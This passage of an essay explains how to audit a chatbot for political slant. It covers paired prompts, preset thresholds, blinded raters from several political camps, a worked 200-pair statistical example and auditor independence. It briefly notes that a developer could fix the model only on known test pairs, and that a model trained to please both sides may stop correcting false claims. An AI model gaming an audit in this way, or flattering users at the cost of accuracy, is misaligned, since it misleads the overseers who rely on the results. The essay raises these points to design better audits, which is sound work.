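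If the answer does not reappear, the senator may still have reported it accurately. The developer may have updated the model since, in which case the auditor should test the old version if the company has kept it.

### New prompts and a threshold

Reproducing the senator's pair shows only that her examples are real. To find out whether they are typical, the auditor needs prompts that the senator did not choose. One way to get them is to list the subjects and kinds of request that her claim covers, let people from both parties add to the list, and draw from it at random. Hand-picked prompts can mislead in the same way as the selective reporting Murphy and Cacace describe on social media, where opponents report everything an activist posts and reviewers remove some harmless posts by mistake.

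Each new prompt needs a counterpart that swaps the political sides and changes nothing else. This is the best-established step, because Anthropic has published results from paired prompts for each of its models since February 2025. Making the two prompts equally demanding is difficult. For example, "Repeal our city's rent control" is a milder request than "freeze every rent in the country", and a chatbot might reasonably add more warnings to the second. People from both parties should check the pairs before anyone runs them.

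The auditor should also write down in advance how many pairs to run, how large a gap will count as slant, and what the company will do if the audit finds slant. The same threshold must apply whoever complains. Otherwise the company can dismiss an eight-point gap when a student reports it and call the same gap alarming when a Senate committee chair does. The threshold can depend on the harm, so it might be lower for refusing to give voting information than for refusing to tell jokes. It can't be zero, because almost any model will show some gap by chance.

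### Factual differences and human raters

When a gap appears, the auditor must check whether the facts explain it, just as different base rates can explain unequal suspensions. For example, the chatbot may have refused one side's requests more often because more of them included a false polling date. The auditor can test this by correcting the date and running those pairs again. If the gap disappears, the false date caused it; otherwise, something else did. A developer that offers a factual explanation should have to name the fact and supply the evidence, not just say that one party is generally more extreme.

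Refusals are fairly easy to count, but deciding which of two speeches is weaker takes judgement. The raters should come from several political camps and should not know who complained, which company made the model or how other raters scored the speeches. The auditor usually can't hide which side a speech is on.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, shows part of this in practice. The researchers fixed their design and analysis plan before two people rated 50 pairs of answers. They drew half the pairs at random and chose the other half because two AI judges disagreed about them most. The raters worked separately and did not see the AI judges' scores. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same score 66% of the time and were within one point 99% of the time. But both were master's students in language technology, and they saw the countries' real names, so their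 agreement can't rule out a shared bias. Hall's survey is stronger on this point because it had thousands of raters from both parties.

The form that raters fill in can also affect their verdict. Facebook's reviewers used to decide whether to remove a post and then answer questions about why. In 2019 the company tested a form that put the questions first, and reviewers said it was easier to use. Raters of the rent-control speeches could count the warnings and arguments in each speech before saying which is weaker. That order makes it harder to start with a verdict and then look for reasons.

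The auditor should report the scores separately for each camp. If raters from both camps think opponents of rent control got the weaker speech, the finding is strong. If only raters who oppose rent control think so, the scores can't show which camp is mistaken, and adding more raters from the same two camps won't settle it. Comparing specific features of the speeches, such as the number of warnings in each, might settle it.

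### An invented case with 200 pairs

Suppose a party, side A, complains that a chatbot refuses to write its campaign material. An auditor draws 200 matched pairs of requests and gets these results.

| | Answers side B | Refuses side B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers side A** | 172 pairs | 4 pairs |
| **Refuses side A** | 20 pairs | 4 pairs |

The chatbot refused side A 24 times out of 200 (12%) and side B 8 times (4%), a gap of 8 percentage points. Pairs in which it treated both requests alike don't affect the gap, so it can also be calculated from the other 24 pairs. The chatbot refused only side A in 20 of these and only side B in 4, and the difference of 16 is 8% of 200.

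Another 200 prompts would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(20 + 4 − (20 − 4)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 8 gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation. If the chatbot were equally likely to refuse either side, a split of the 24 pairs at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur only about once in 650 tests.

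Whether the gap is large enough to act on depends on the threshold. A developer that had promised to act if the whole interval lay above 2 points would now have to act, while one that had chosen 5 points would need more pairs before it could decide. Either rule is defensible, so the developer must choose one before seeing the result. With only 50 pairs and the same refusal rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the chatbot favoured anyone.

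The auditor would still have to check that the pairs are independent, because the interval is valid only if they are. A chatbot that refuses one request about immigration will probably refuse others. If the 200 pairs contained only as much information as 70 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 0 to 16 points. If most of the 20 refusals concerned immigration, the auditor should limit the finding to immigration rather than extend it to side A's politics in general.

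The paired requests may also have differed in more than their political side. The auditor should reread the 24 pairs and look for false claims, threats or names of private individuals that appeared only in side A's requests. The auditor should also run each pair several times, in case some refusals happened by chance, and check a sample of the answers that counted as help. If the chatbot often gave side B a polite paragraph with no campaign material, those answers were also refusals, and the real gap is smaller.

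Finally, a filter may have caused the refusals by reacting to a particular word. Side A would still have received worse service, so the finding would hold, but the developer would need to fix the filter rather than retrain the model.

### Testing the correction

A developer that knows the 200 pairs can fix the chatbot's answers to them and change nothing else. The auditor should therefore draw twice as many pairs at the start and withhold half from the team making the correction. The Center for AI Safety did something similar when it tested its retrained model on Anthropic's prompts as well as its own.

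The auditor should apply the original threshold in both directions, because a correction can overshoot. If the chatbot now refuses side A 4% of the time and side B 12%, side B has reason to complain. The auditor must also report each side's refusal rate as well as the difference, because a chatbot that refused both sides 12% of the time would have no gap but would be no more helpful to either. The auditor must also quickly check factual accuracy, since a model trained to please both sides may stop correcting false claims from either.

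The developer should then publish the complaint, the model version the auditor tested, the prompts, the answers, the threshold, the results for each side and any change to the model. It can withhold the reserved prompts until it no longer needs them. It should also publish when it finds no slant, as Facebook did over Trending Topics. If it changes the model anyway, it should explain why, so that people can judge whether it was correcting a fault or trying to quiet a critic.

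The company has to commit to publishing the results before it sees them. Otherwise, it can release the flattering findings and withhold the rest by calling them preliminary. Murphy writes that Facebook had not committed to releasing reports when she began its civil rights audit, and that it did so only after pressure from advocates.

### Who should run the audit

The developer can start an audit fastest, though it also has the most to lose if the audit finds a gap. It already has the old model versions, system prompts and filter logs that an auditor needs to find the gap's cause.

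An outside body has less reason to protect the company. It can also do more with a chatbot than it could with Facebook, because anyone can send a chatbot 200 pairs of prompts, whereas only Facebook could count the posts it had removed. Outsiders could therefore choose the prompts, recruit the raters and apply the threshold, while the developer supplied the records and made the correction. They would still depend on the developer to tell them if it changed the model during the audit.

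An auditor hired from outside a company may still depend on it for business. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, limits this. Auditors must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, they must promise not to do so for the next 12, and their fee must not depend on the result. Both of Facebook's reviews predate these rules, and it is not clear that either would have met them. Kyl said that Facebook was a client of his law firm. Murphy and Cacace agreed to go on advising Facebook after their audit, and Cacace's firm was helping to develop its civil-rights training. An AI developer could adopt the same limits voluntarily and let people from opposing parties approve the auditor.

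A government can force a company to hand over records, which no private auditor can do. But officials of either party should not score answers about themselves and their rivals. A law could require a published audit and let people outside government choose the prompts and raters.

The company's staff who manage relations with politicians should not decide whether a complaint succeeds. The Oversight Board, a panel that Facebook set up to review its hardest decisions about posts, considered this problem when it examined cross-check, a programme that gives selected users' posts extra review to prevent mistaken removals. It recommended that the team running cross-check not report to the public policy or government relations teams, and that specialists independent of those teams choose who gets the extra review.

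Meta accepted both recommendations only in part. It replied that its operations staff, who ran much of the programme, already had separate management. It said the policy team understood local conditions but was one of several teams that gave advice, and that no single team's views settled a decision. Local knowledge is also useful in an audit. Someone who deals with Indian politicians may notice that two prompts about Indian parties are not really equivalent. That person can say so in writing before the test begins, and does not need to set the threshold, score the answers or approve the correction.

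Separate management also has a limit because, as Meta acknowledged, "all teams ultimately ladder up to the same leadership". A chief executive can overrule an audit, just as Zuckerberg overruled his staff on Alex Jones. A developer can't easily prevent that, but it can require whoever overrules the auditor to explain why in a signed statement, and publish the statement with the results.
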